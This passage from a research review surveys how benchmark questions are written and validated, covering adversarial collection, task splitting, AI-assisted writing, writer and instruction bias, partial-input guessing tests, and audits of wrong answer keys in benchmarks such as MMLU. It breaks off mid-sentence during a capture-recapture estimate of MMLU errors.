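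The expert protocol may have taught people to write harder questions, or it may have selected the few who already could, since only 20% of the 150 people who completed the tutorial reached the final round. The trial can't separate these two effects. This hardly matters to a benchmark builder who plans to adopt the whole protocol, but it matters more to one who wants to keep the selection and skip the feedback. Skipping the feedback would not save the roughly 30 minutes experts spent grading each writer, because the selection also required that grading.

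The $3.76 per question includes pay for practice questions that the researchers threw away, and adding the experts' time raises it to $4.23. After training, each question cost $1.75, the same as in the baseline. If the trained writers had produced ten times as many questions, the extra $2 or so per question would have fallen to about 20 cents, but the benchmark would then have depended heavily on a few people's habits.

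The expert questions were harder, and Nangia and colleagues think this may be because their answer options were subtle. The options averaged 9.1 words, against 3.7 in the baseline, and more often rephrased the passage. The questions themselves were not more original. In samples of 200, 15% of the expert questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", against 3% of the baseline ones. Subtle options are a real source of difficulty for readers, but a builder who wants questions about one particular skill would probably have to ask for them.

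The study also measured difficulty only against two models available in 2021. The stronger one had half the expert gap of the other, and the order of the protocols differed between them. On unanimous questions, RoBERTa's gap was wider for the crowd questions than for the baseline ones, while UnifiedQA's was narrower. GPT-4o has since matched people on a sample of QuALITY's hard questions, so current models would probably miss very few of the questions in this study. The finding that crowd grading is weak will likely hold up longer than the other results, since the graders' poor agreement doesn't depend on any model.

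Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested another kind of expert help in collecting natural language inference data. In one protocol, a linguist studied the incoming data and added constraints to the task to fill the gaps. Another protocol added a chatroom where linguists and workers could talk. The linguist's involvement made the data more reliably challenging than a baseline without lowering its quality, but the chatroom had no measurable effect. The harder data was not clearly better for training in either study.

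### Seven sources of text

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) tested whether harder texts yield harder questions, using passages from seven sources that ranged from children's stories to graduate school entrance exams. Writers who had passed a two-part test received passages drawn at random and wrote one question about each. The finished set had 620 questions per source, half of them by writers who were trying to write questions that a model would get wrong. The table covers the questions on which two validators both agreed with the writer.

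| Source | People (%) | Average of eight models (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (children's stories) | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 |
| RACE (school English exams) | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 |
| ReClor (graduate and law school exams) | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 |
| Project Gutenberg (fiction) | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| *Slate* (magazine articles) | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 |

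Sugawara and colleagues conclude that a text's source, length and readability don't significantly affect question difficulty. The largest gap is almost twice the smallest, but contrary to expectation, the easiest texts produced the widest gap. The gaps for *Slate* and Project Gutenberg, which supplied most of QuALITY, were among the narrowest.

Passage length and the time a writer spent on a question had almost no correlation with the gap (0.01 and 0.02, respectively). Passages with a higher reading level, measured as a US school grade, had slightly smaller gaps. This correlation (−0.08) is statistically significant with about 3,900 questions, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The researchers suggest that people make more mistakes on complex passages, which would narrow the gap by lowering human accuracy.

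The source of a passage did affect the kinds of questions people wrote. They wrote more questions about logic for technical passages, more about time and place for stories, and few about an author's attitude for Wikipedia articles. Benchmark builders who want varied questions should therefore vary the texts, and don't need to look for difficult prose.

These experiments don't show whether the same results would hold for long documents. The passages had at most about 700 words, which take under three minutes to read, so a writer could keep the whole text in mind. A QuALITY text can be 6,000 words long, and much of its difficulty may come from finding and connecting the relevant parts. Passage length also depended on the source and was not assigned by the researchers. To isolate the effect of length, they would have had to cut the same documents to several lengths and give each writer one version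 at random.

### Writing questions to defeat a model

QuALITY's builders chose their 45-second check over adversarial collection, in which writers immediately see a model's answer and earn a reward if it is wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested the adversarial method in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, a randomised study with 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. Some writers tried to fool the model BERT, some tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and some saw no model. All three groups wrote five extractive questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those who faced a model earned 15 cents more for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

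The researchers collected over 150,000 questions in seven months, for about $50,000. They then built matched training sets. For every passage on which at least one question had beaten the model, they took:

- the questions that beat it;
- the same number of questions chosen at random from the adversarial group, whether or not they beat it;
- the same number from the writers who had seen no model.

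They trained three models on each set and tested them on other data. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on test questions that earlier researchers had also collected adversarially. A RoBERTa model trained on the questions that beat BERT scored 6 to 10 points higher in exact match than one trained on ordinary questions. On a varied group of 12 other benchmarks, ordinary questions usually made better training data. For BERT, the advantage was statistically significant on nine of the 12 and more than ten points on six of them. Training on adversarial questions did often help on DROP, whose builders had also collected its questions adversarially.

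Models trained on the random adversarial questions generally performed better than models trained on the successful ones. So keeping only the questions that defeat a model, as some builders do, seems to do more harm than asking writers to try to defeat it.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, found the opposite on the same group of other benchmarks. They also assigned workers at random, and a model trained on their adversarial questions reached an F1 of 58.8, against 52.0 for one trained on ordinary questions. Several differences could explain this. Their training sets had only 2,000 questions each, and they note that adversarial data helps more when there is little data. Their passages could be several times longer. They also used a model that was hard to fool. Writers succeeded with only 1.9% of their questions, so the adversarial set was closer to the random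 set of Kaushik and colleagues than to their set of questions that fooled the model.

Both studies judge questions by how well they train a model, which only indirectly shows how well they would test one. For a benchmark, the change in the mix of questions matters more. Kaushik and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each set by type. In the random sample of questions written against BERT, 18 needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions. "When" questions, which BERT probably handled well, fell from 148 in the ordinary development set to 50 in an equally large set of questions that fooled BERT. People writing against ELECTRA did not write noticeably more numerical questions. The choice of model therefore affects what the benchmark tests.

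Adversarially written questions were also harder for other models of the time. Sugawara and colleagues randomly assigned writers to ordinary or adversarial writing and tested the questions on eight models, none of which was the model the adversarial writers were trying to beat. The average gap between human and model accuracy was 8.8 percentage points on the ordinary questions and 21.5 on the adversarial ones. The adversarial questions were slightly harder for people too, whose accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Validators confirmed 88.7% of the adversarial questions, compared with 92.0% of the ordinary ones.

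### Splitting the work into small steps

Builders who cut a long job into pieces expect people to make fewer mistakes on each piece. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 110 people with three simple jobs: adding up a receipt, sorting seven lines by a rule, and transcribing 30 seconds of speech. Each person did one of the jobs both ways, whole and in small steps, with the order of the two chosen at random.

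The small steps took longer overall. The receipt took about 42 seconds more, because people had to type a running total after every item. Transcription took about the same time either way, probably because people were already stopping the recording every few seconds. People made fewer errors with the small steps in all three jobs, and 77% said the small steps were easier.

These jobs suit splitting, since each item on a receipt can be added without understanding the others. Cheng and colleagues point out that many complex tasks lack this structure. Annotating a debate speech several minutes long is one example. In *Crowd-sourcing annotation of complex NLU tasks*, Lavee, Kotlerman and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to mark which claims from a list each speaker had made. In the split version, an annotator saw one sentence and one claim. Pairing about 29 sentences with 66 claims would have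 produced nearly 1,900 pairs per speech, so the researchers checked each claim only against the few sentences whose wording was closest to it.

Annotators then labelled the same claims with the whole speech in front of them. Of the claims that looked absent in the split version, 28% turned out to be present, often because the speaker had made the point across several sentences. The whole-speech annotators also rejected 102 claims that the split version had accepted. In 78% of these cases the sentence annotator had been wrong, often after misreading a sentence out of context. The comparison wasn't randomised, and some misses happened because nobody had shown an annotator the right sentence, though for a benchmark builder that is still a drawback of splitting.

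On whole speeches, ordinary crowd workers agreed much less than experts did (an average kappa of 0.24 against 0.40), and Lavee and colleagues classed only 86 of 211 workers as reliable. A hand-picked group of 28 then reached 0.45. Keeping the text whole was feasible, but only with screening that removes most applicants.

A judgment can be split into smaller ones without splitting the text. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways for people to check long summaries for factual errors. In the usual method, an annotator gives the whole summary one score. In the paper's method, the annotator marks each clause as supported by the source or not, and the score is the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each of 120 summaries by each method. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 for whole-summary scores and 7.8 for clause-based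 scores. The largest drop, from 18.5 to 6.8, was on SQuALITY, a dataset of summaries of QuALITY's stories.

Some of that drop occurs because averaging many yes-or-no answers smooths out individual errors. The whole-summary scores for SQuALITY also came from an earlier study with other annotators, so annotators were not randomly assigned to the two methods. Still, both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the clause scores weren't measuring something entirely different.

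Judging clauses is slow, so Krishna and colleagues estimated the effect of having each annotator judge a random half of them. The summaries ranked in much the same order as with full scores (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is the same order), but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. For the medical summaries, the advantage of judging clauses over scoring whole summaries disappeared when annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer. A question-answering benchmark with paragraph-length answers could use the same design, though someone would still have to read the source.

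### AI help for writers

Bartolo and colleagues compared 20 settings, 18 of which gave writers an assistant, a small language model. The writer highlighted an answer in the passage, the assistant suggested a question, and the writer could accept, edit or ignore it. In some settings the assistant also suggested the answer. Some settings showed the suggestions the assistant rated most likely, and others showed those that a separate question-answering model had answered incorrectly. The table shows five of the 20 settings.

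| How writers worked | Median seconds per question | Valid questions that beat the model (%) | F1 on other benchmarks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, no help | 57.2 | 0.63 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary writing, likeliest suggestions | 37.5 | 0.62 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial writing, no help | 61.5 | 1.86 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial writing, likeliest suggested questions and answers | 38.5 | 5.63 | 55.9 |
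| Adversarial writing, suggested questions and answers that a model had failed | 44.2 | 9.46 | 55.2 |

Suggestions cut the time per question by about a third, and the right kind made the share of questions that beat the model five times as large. But in all 15 settings that combined adversarial writing with an assistant, the model trained on the resulting questions did worse on other benchmarks than one trained on unassisted adversarial questions, by 0.4 to 4.3 points (last column). Assistance did improve results on one difficult adversarial test, by up to 6.1 points. One possible reason for both results is that an assistant that learned from adversarial questions suggests similar ones, which prepare the model better for that test than for other benchmarks.

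The assistant was BART, a model far weaker than today's chatbots. Writers asked it for less than one suggestion per question on average, so they wrote some questions without it. A writer in a hurry might use a current model to write all of the questions.

### AI help for validators

Attempts to help validators have been less promising. Krishna and colleagues tested one modest aid, a program that highlighted the source sentences most likely to bear on a clause. They planted errors in 50 clauses, left 50 alone, and asked annotators to find the errors. Annotators were right 93% of the time and took 41 seconds per clause without highlights, compared with 92% and 48 seconds with them. Even with perfect highlights, which the researchers marked by hand, accuracy was 92%.

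Highlights clearly helped only on the first five clauses of a summary, where they cut the time per clause from 116 seconds to 85. After that, annotators knew the text well enough not to need them. In a questionnaire, three of five annotators said highlights could not replace reading the whole source, and the other two said they sometimes could for the stories. These results give little support for using highlights to reduce reading.

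The 2025 experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which suggested theme labels did not save workers time, also measured how the suggestions changed the answer key. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When workers could see GPT-4's labels, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

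The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both keys. Its F1 was 0.47 on the key that people made alone and 0.79 on the key they made while looking at its suggestions. The F1 of Meta's Llama model rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Workers' findings also changed. In a set of conversations about vaccination, unaided workers found four quotations in which someone based a decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's labels found 19.

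Nobody can say which key was right, because the themes were open to interpretation and unaided workers agreed only moderately at best. GPT-4 may have noticed some things that people missed. But its labels matched Llama's (an F1 of 0.62) better than either model's matched the unaided workers', so a second model would have been a poor way to decide which key was right.

Neither experiment asked people to write or validate reading questions, so it is still unclear whether validators of such questions would follow suggestions as readily. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, and Schroeder and colleagues had no agreed right answers. A direct test would show a current model's answer to a random half of a benchmark's validators, have the rest answer without it, and compare both groups' verdicts with an answer key that experts had settled beforehand.

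## Patterns that annotators and instructions leave in the data

Without a controlled experiment on how a benchmark was collected, researchers have to look for traces of the method in the finished data. They usually look for annotation artefacts, which are patterns that come from the way people made the data and let a system guess answers without the intended skill. For example, if a writer takes more care over the right option than over the three wrong ones, the right options will tend to be longer, and a system trained on this writer's questions can score well by choosing the longest option.

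This kind of analysis can show that a pattern exists, but it seldom shows the cause, because workers choose which tasks to accept, writers get different texts, and builders drop people and change the instructions midway. If a system does badly on one writer's questions, the writer may have an unusual style, a difficult set of texts, or a talent for hard questions. Other patterns don't come from individual writers. For example, questions share wording with a passage when writers see only a short chunk of text.

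### Writers' habits

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets whose builders had recorded who wrote each example. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions, each based on a science fact, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and MNLI has sentence pairs for natural language inference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, five people wrote more than half of the questions.

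| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share by the most productive writer | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Share by the top five writers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on five groups of unseen writers (points) | −23 to −12 | −10 to +7 | −5 to +3 |

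Geva and colleagues trained BERT twice on each dataset, once on the examples alone and once with a code identifying the writer of each example. The code contains no information about science, yet adding it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by more than four points. The model presumably learned how each writer's wording relates to the right answer. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance.

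A model's input doesn't normally include who wrote the question, so the researchers also tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. They trained it to recognise each dataset's five most productive writers. Its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, and below 0.5 on MNLI.

The researchers next tested whether a model could answer questions by writers whose work was not in its training data. They held out questions from five writers at a time, all of whom had written few, and compared the results with a random split of the same size. In OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by up to 23 points. Each group had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but even the smallest drop was 12 points. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups.

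A drop in accuracy on questions from writers absent from the training set might only mean that those questions are harder. To separate style from difficulty, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's questions into the training set. They removed other examples at random to keep the training set the same size. If the questions were just hard, adding a few to the training set should make little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers, so unfamiliarity had caused much of the difficulty.

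This step can't show exactly what was unfamiliar to the model. Someone who wrote 1,300 questions about science facts probably repeated both topics and phrases, and the model could have learned either. The distinction matters little for interpreting the score, because in both cases the model does better on these writers' questions than it would on a new writer's.

In MNLI, moving examples into the training set changed almost nothing, which suggests that its writers differed mostly in how difficult their examples were. Geva and colleagues think the dataset's size and its more even spread of writers made the model more robust. Without its top writer's examples, MNLI still has more than 360,000. But MNLI also differs from the other two datasets in its task, so the comparison can't show which feature made the model more robust.

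### Example questions that workers copy

Habits that many question writers share may come from the benchmark builder's instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call this instruction bias in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They collected the instructions for 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. Each set of instructions usually had fewer than 20 example questions. For each benchmark, they looked for word sequences that recurred in the examples, merged similar ones and kept the most common pattern. They then counted how many questions in the finished benchmark contained that pattern.

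On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the example questions and 60.5% of the finished ones. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pattern | Example questions with it | Test questions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (how long events last) | "How long did", "How long was" and similar | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP (arithmetic on a passage) | "How many" field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 62.5% |
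| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | "What is the name" and similar | 36.4% | 60% |
| MultiRC (combining several sentences) | "What is", "What did" and similar | 14.3% | 41.5% |

These figures overstate the influence of the instructions. MultiRC's pattern appears in only one of its seven example questions, and people would have written plenty of "What did" questions without it. The builder's goals may also shape both the examples and the collected questions. A builder who wants questions about duration will choose "how long" examples and may reject other kinds of question. Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching that benchmark's own instructions.

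Their better evidence is a small survey in which ten graduate students in language research wrote questions for the MC-TACO and Quoref tasks, from instructions with and without examples. With examples, the share of "how long" questions rose from 38% to 68%, and the share asking for a name rose from 8% to 32%. The number of different patterns fell from 10 to 4 for MC-TACO and from 9 to 5 for Quoref. The students weren't crowd workers, and ten people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 38% baseline suggests that the task itself accounts for more than half of the "how long" questions written with examples.

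Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the benchmarks and compared their F1 scores on test questions with and without the pattern. The smaller models averaged 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the others, and the larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. When the smaller models trained only on questions with the pattern, the gap between their scores grew from 4 points to 13.7, with 55.9 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others.

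In DROP, five forms of "how many" question make up most of the test. A model trained only on those forms scored 75.7 on them and 31.8 on everything else. When trained on all the data, it scored 76.0 on those forms and 78.9 on the other questions, so the prevalence of the five forms didn't inflate its score. But the score mostly measures how well the model answers five kinds of counting question.

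### Removing part of the input

Researchers can also hide something a system should need, such as the question, text or documents, and see how many answers it still gets right. A score well above chance means the answers are available some other way. QuALITY tested this by giving a model only the questions and options.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports a test of this kind for MADQA, whose questions were written by a vendor's experienced staff. Six models answered roughly 500 test questions without seeing any of the PDF documents. They were told to guess every time, and to choose at random on yes-or-no questions. They averaged 11.2% correct, ranging from 9.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.2% for GPT-5. MADQA's builders attribute about 3 points of this to chance and about 8 to memory, because the documents are public and the models probably saw some of them in training. For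 instance, GPT-5 correctly answered when a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened.

The 11.2-point total is more reliable than its split between chance and memory. The estimate for chance is half of each model's correct answers to yes/no and two-way questions, which contributed about 6 points. But if a model guessed at random on all of those questions, all of its correct answers to them would be due to luck. The other 5 points came from questions that asked for a specific fact, where a lucky guess is unlikely, so memory probably accounts for between 5 and 8 points.

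The builders point out that the models were right on more than half of the yes/no and two-way questions, which suggests some knowledge. But an uneven answer key would also produce this result. If the answer to most of the writers' yes/no questions is yes, a model that leans towards yes will beat 50% without knowing anything. When given the documents, the best systems score above 80%, so guessing explains little of their performance.

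Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the question. All 12 did better than chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions on which random guessing gets about 25%.

Balepur and colleagues tested the common view among researchers that such results prove the data is bad. They classified 180 written explanations that three of the models gave for their choices. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the messiest number. More often the models ruled out false statements, recalled facts or tried to infer the missing question. When they chose the right option on ARC, the question they had inferred matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong option.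 This suggests the models succeeded more by reasoning well than by exploiting flaws in the benchmark. However, ARC dates from 2018, and the models may have remembered some of its questions.

A builder can use this test to repair a question. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A Gemini model chose the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

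*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguished shortcuts from questions that models could infer from the options, and applied the test to 12 benchmarks. A question counted as having a shortcut only if a majority of three models chose the right option without seeing the question, and the question they inferred differed from the original. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. The shortcut rate was 12% for MMLU, which consists of exam questions, 23% for the crowd-written SocialIQA, and 31% for HellaSwag, whose wrong options a model wrote. These rates are estimates, since the model that judged whether the inferred and original questions matched agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

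Shortcuts distorted scores less than one might expect. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with shortcuts, the ranking of ten models stayed the same, and on most benchmarks the models had done slightly worse on those questions than on the rest. The exception was Super GPQA, a 2025 benchmark that experts wrote with help from models, where the ten models averaged 53% on questions with shortcuts and 47% on the others.

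Some builders now filter out questions that models can answer with part of the input removed. For *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about people's movements in video, the builders dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least one of three other models answered correctly without the video. With four options and independent random guesses, this rule would also delete about one sound question in seven by chance. It also makes a later guessing test with the same models nearly useless, because the builders have already removed many of the questions those models guessed correctly.

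### Whose knowledge the questions test

Annotators also bring their own knowledge and language to the questions. SQuAD's workers all lived in the United States or Canada, and QuALITY's writers in the United States. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) reviewed the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks, 29 of which were only in English. The exception, XQuAD, is a translation of part of SQuAD. Only one paper reported any steps to represent different groups fairly. The researchers also looked up the people and places in 20 of the datasets and found skews by gender, religion and region.

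Most of the papers gave too little information about the annotators to show whether they caused those skews. The skews could plausibly also come from the source texts, since many of the benchmarks use Wikipedia, which covers some places and people far better than others.

Exam questions have the same problem, so hiring clearly isn't the only cause. *Global MMLU* (2024) reports that 86.5% of MMLU's culturally sensitive questions concern Western culture, and that 73.9% of those, or nearly two-thirds of all the culturally sensitive questions, require knowledge about the United States. Translation doesn't fix this, because a translated question still tests the same knowledge. Translators putting English benchmarks into African languages for *Uhura* (2024) came across a question about what Nevada has produced more of than any other US state since 1961 (gold), and another about the British slang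 word "chav".

One writer can also make a benchmark look more international than it is. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and they traced all 117 to a single contributor. These questions make up 2.7% of the benchmark, so a model that answered them correctly could score nearly three percentage points higher than an otherwise equal model that missed them. Counting questions by country would overstate how well SimpleQA covers Colombia, because nearly all of its questions about the country ask for the same type of date.

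### When a model writes the questions

Having a model write the questions replaces many writers with one, which could make writer bias worse. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, then tested all three models on them. When the texts were in languages the models know poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara, each model tended to rank better on its own texts than on the others', even when an independent program did the scoring. The advantage was at most about a quarter of a place in the three-model ranking. It grew when the model that wrote the texts also did the scoring, and was close to zero for texts in English.

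The cause seems to be repetition. The models kept reusing their own phrases in the languages they handle poorly, and when Xu and colleagues kept only the most varied quarter of each model's texts, the advantage shrank. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed which texts they used.

*DevBench* (2026), a test of computer programming, also found little bias of this kind. Three models from different companies wrote the problems, and models had no significant advantage on problems written by a model from their own company. The model rankings on the three sets were very similar, with a correlation of at least 0.91.

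Model-written questions may still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies. After many rounds of revising the prompts, a researcher judged 89% of the DROP questions and 73% of the CondaQA questions valid. Five models scored 17 to 24 F1 points higher on the new DROP questions than on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, GPT-4o ranked last on the human-written questions but first on the generated ones.

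Another part of the DROP gap arises because the original writers had to produce questions that an older model got wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Gill and colleagues also kept only generated questions on which at least two of three people agreed, which probably removed some hard ones.

There may also be a trade-off between validity and variety. *YourBench* (2025) tested several models as question writers. OpenAI's o3-mini produced some of the most consistently valid questions but with little variety, while a Qwen model produced more varied questions that were slightly less often valid.

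### Remedies and how well they work

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) supports this with a dataset of questions that ten people wrote about videos. A model that saw no video guessed less well on questions from a writer it hadn't trained on. But using separate writers does nothing about instruction bias, because a second group who receive the same instructions will copy the same examples. Separating writers also matters less for recent benchmarks that have no training questions, such as SimpleQA, because a model can't learn a writer's habits from them before the test, though it can still benefit if one writer fills the test with a single kind of fact.

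A cap on each writer's share deals with that problem directly. If SimpleQA's builders had limited each contributor to 1% of the questions, SimpleQA could have had at most 43 of the Colombian dates. There is little evidence that caps improve benchmarks more generally, because none of these studies imposed one and measured the result. MNLI had less concentrated authorship and less writer bias, but it was also far larger. A cap also raises the training cost per question, because each writer produces fewer questions. A low cap isn't possible for a language in which a builder can find only two good writers.

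To reduce copying, Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of varied questions. Their survey supports the idea indirectly, since people who saw no examples wrote more varied questions. But adding examples alone doesn't seem to be enough. In five of the 14 benchmarks, including Quoref, the pattern was more common in the finished data than in the instructions, and most of those five had relatively many examples. Removing the examples altogether would probably lead more workers to misunderstand the task. Builders can also prescribe the type of question, as ViDoRe V3's builders did for half of the queries that people wrote.

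Recruiting by nationality is the most direct remedy for cultural skew. *CulturalBench* (2024) recruited people on Prolific by nationality and collected questions about 45 countries and regions, with between 17 and 59 for each. Its questions are spread far more evenly across countries than MMLU's, but there are too few per country to compare countries. Nigeria has 34 questions, so a score near 50% on them could be off by about 17 points either way.

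## What re-checking published benchmarks has found

Finding how many gold answers are wrong requires an audit, in which people or models re-check a published answer key, because the number can't be determined from patterns in the finished questions. Auditors decide which questions to check, who checks them, whether the reviewers see the existing answer, and what counts as an error. These decisions alone can change the measured error rate several-fold.

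### How an audit works

Checking a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it is a slow way to find errors. If 3% of the gold answers are wrong, a reviewer reads about 33 questions for each bad one. Many auditors therefore start with questions that one or more models got wrong according to the answer key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on.

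Checking only the questions that models get wrong misses any wrong gold answer that the models share. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, sent reviewers both the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 had got right.

Reviewers who see the existing answer tend to accept it, whether they are re-checking a published benchmark or checking new questions. In the audit for *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests whether misleading context fools models, six annotators from the research group saw the gold answer and were also told to assume that the source facts were correct. Two annotators checked each of 150 questions, and both approved 149 of them. The exception was over whether a Jamie Elliott in the question was the James Harry Elliott in the texts. The 99.3% pass rate shows that the texts were built as planned, but not that the facts behind them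 are true.

A benchmark's measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer key of a medical benchmark. On 445 questions where the four leading models disagreed with one another, it raised objections that survived a second review on 60. It judged that 39 of these were ambiguous, 15 had another equally defensible answer, two were outdated and only four were plainly wrong. The error rate for the 445 questions is therefore 13% if all 60 count as errors, or 1% if only the four plainly wrong ones do.

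Auditors also have to decide whether to repair or exclude faulty questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), for which physicists re-checked several benchmarks, excluded the faulty questions from four of them. In two others, the physicists repaired what they could, for instance by adding a missing boundary condition, and excluded only the questions they couldn't defend. Exclusion is quicker, but it may remove more of the hard questions, since question writers are more likely to make mistakes in those.

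### Why disputed questions can't give the overall rate

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and models' answers differ from the answer key on 100 of them. Reviewers check 50 of those 100 and find that the key is wrong on 30. They can infer that the key is wrong on about 60 of the 100, so it is probably wrong on at least 6% of the benchmark. This estimate doesn't cover errors in the other 900 questions, which they haven't checked.

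If they also check 50 of those 900 and find one wrong answer, the estimate becomes

100 × 30/50 + 900 × 1/50 = 60 + 18 = 78 wrong answers, or 7.8%.

Of the 100 questions checked, 31 had errors, but 31% is not a usable estimate of the benchmark's error rate because half of the sample came from the worst tenth of the benchmark. The estimate of 18 errors among the undisputed questions is also uncertain. One error in a sample of 50 is compatible with almost no errors in those questions or with nearly 100, so a precise estimate requires many more checks where errors are rare.

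*Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) follows this design. Its audit drew 101 flagged and 99 unflagged questions from all 58 sections of the benchmark and kept a fixed weight for each question, so that the results could be scaled up. Both reviewers were native Turkish speakers with degrees, but neither was an expert in every subject. One found that 47 of the 200 questions had more than one right answer, while the other found 31 and left 25 undecided. The reviewers disagreed too much for the audit to produce a reliable rate, even with careful sampling.

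For MMLongBench-Doc-V2, the correctors acknowledge that the overall error rate is unknown because they never ran a random audit. They also left about 95 questions unchanged, mostly because they couldn't prove the answer key wrong even though a capable system disagreed with it. These questions ask a system to count or list things across a document, and such answers are the hardest to check.

### MMLU: errors in copied answer keys

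MMLU's builders took its questions and answers from existing exams and practice tests, not from crowd workers. Some errors were already in those sources, and others arose in the copying. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced a re-annotated version, MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts initially checked 3,000 questions. The faults included missing context and mistakes in extracting text from web pages. The virology section had the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked. For example, one of its gold answers said that the American army went to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Across the whole benchmark, an estimated 6.49% of questions contained an error.

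EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of December 1, 2026, in which Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. They then looked at the 69 questions on which all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

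- The key was wrong in all 63 cases they could settle. Six remained unresolved.
- The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. One question had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose a different option.
- MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 63. The other 29 were new.

One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key has both falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the textbook answer, because the import is counted in spending and then subtracted.

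The 63 errors make up 91% of the disputed questions but only 1.2% of all 5,406, and the true error rate is at least that high. MMLU-Redux had corrected the answer keys for 85 of the same 5,406 questions, and the 12 models unanimously rejected the original key on only 34 of those. Yue and Vance's method would therefore have missed 51 of the 85 known errors, or 60%.

Two incomplete searches of the same questions can give a rough estimate of the total, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the searches were independent, the models' unanimous answers would catch the same share of all the errors as they caught of MMLU-Redux's, which is 34 of 85. The total would then be

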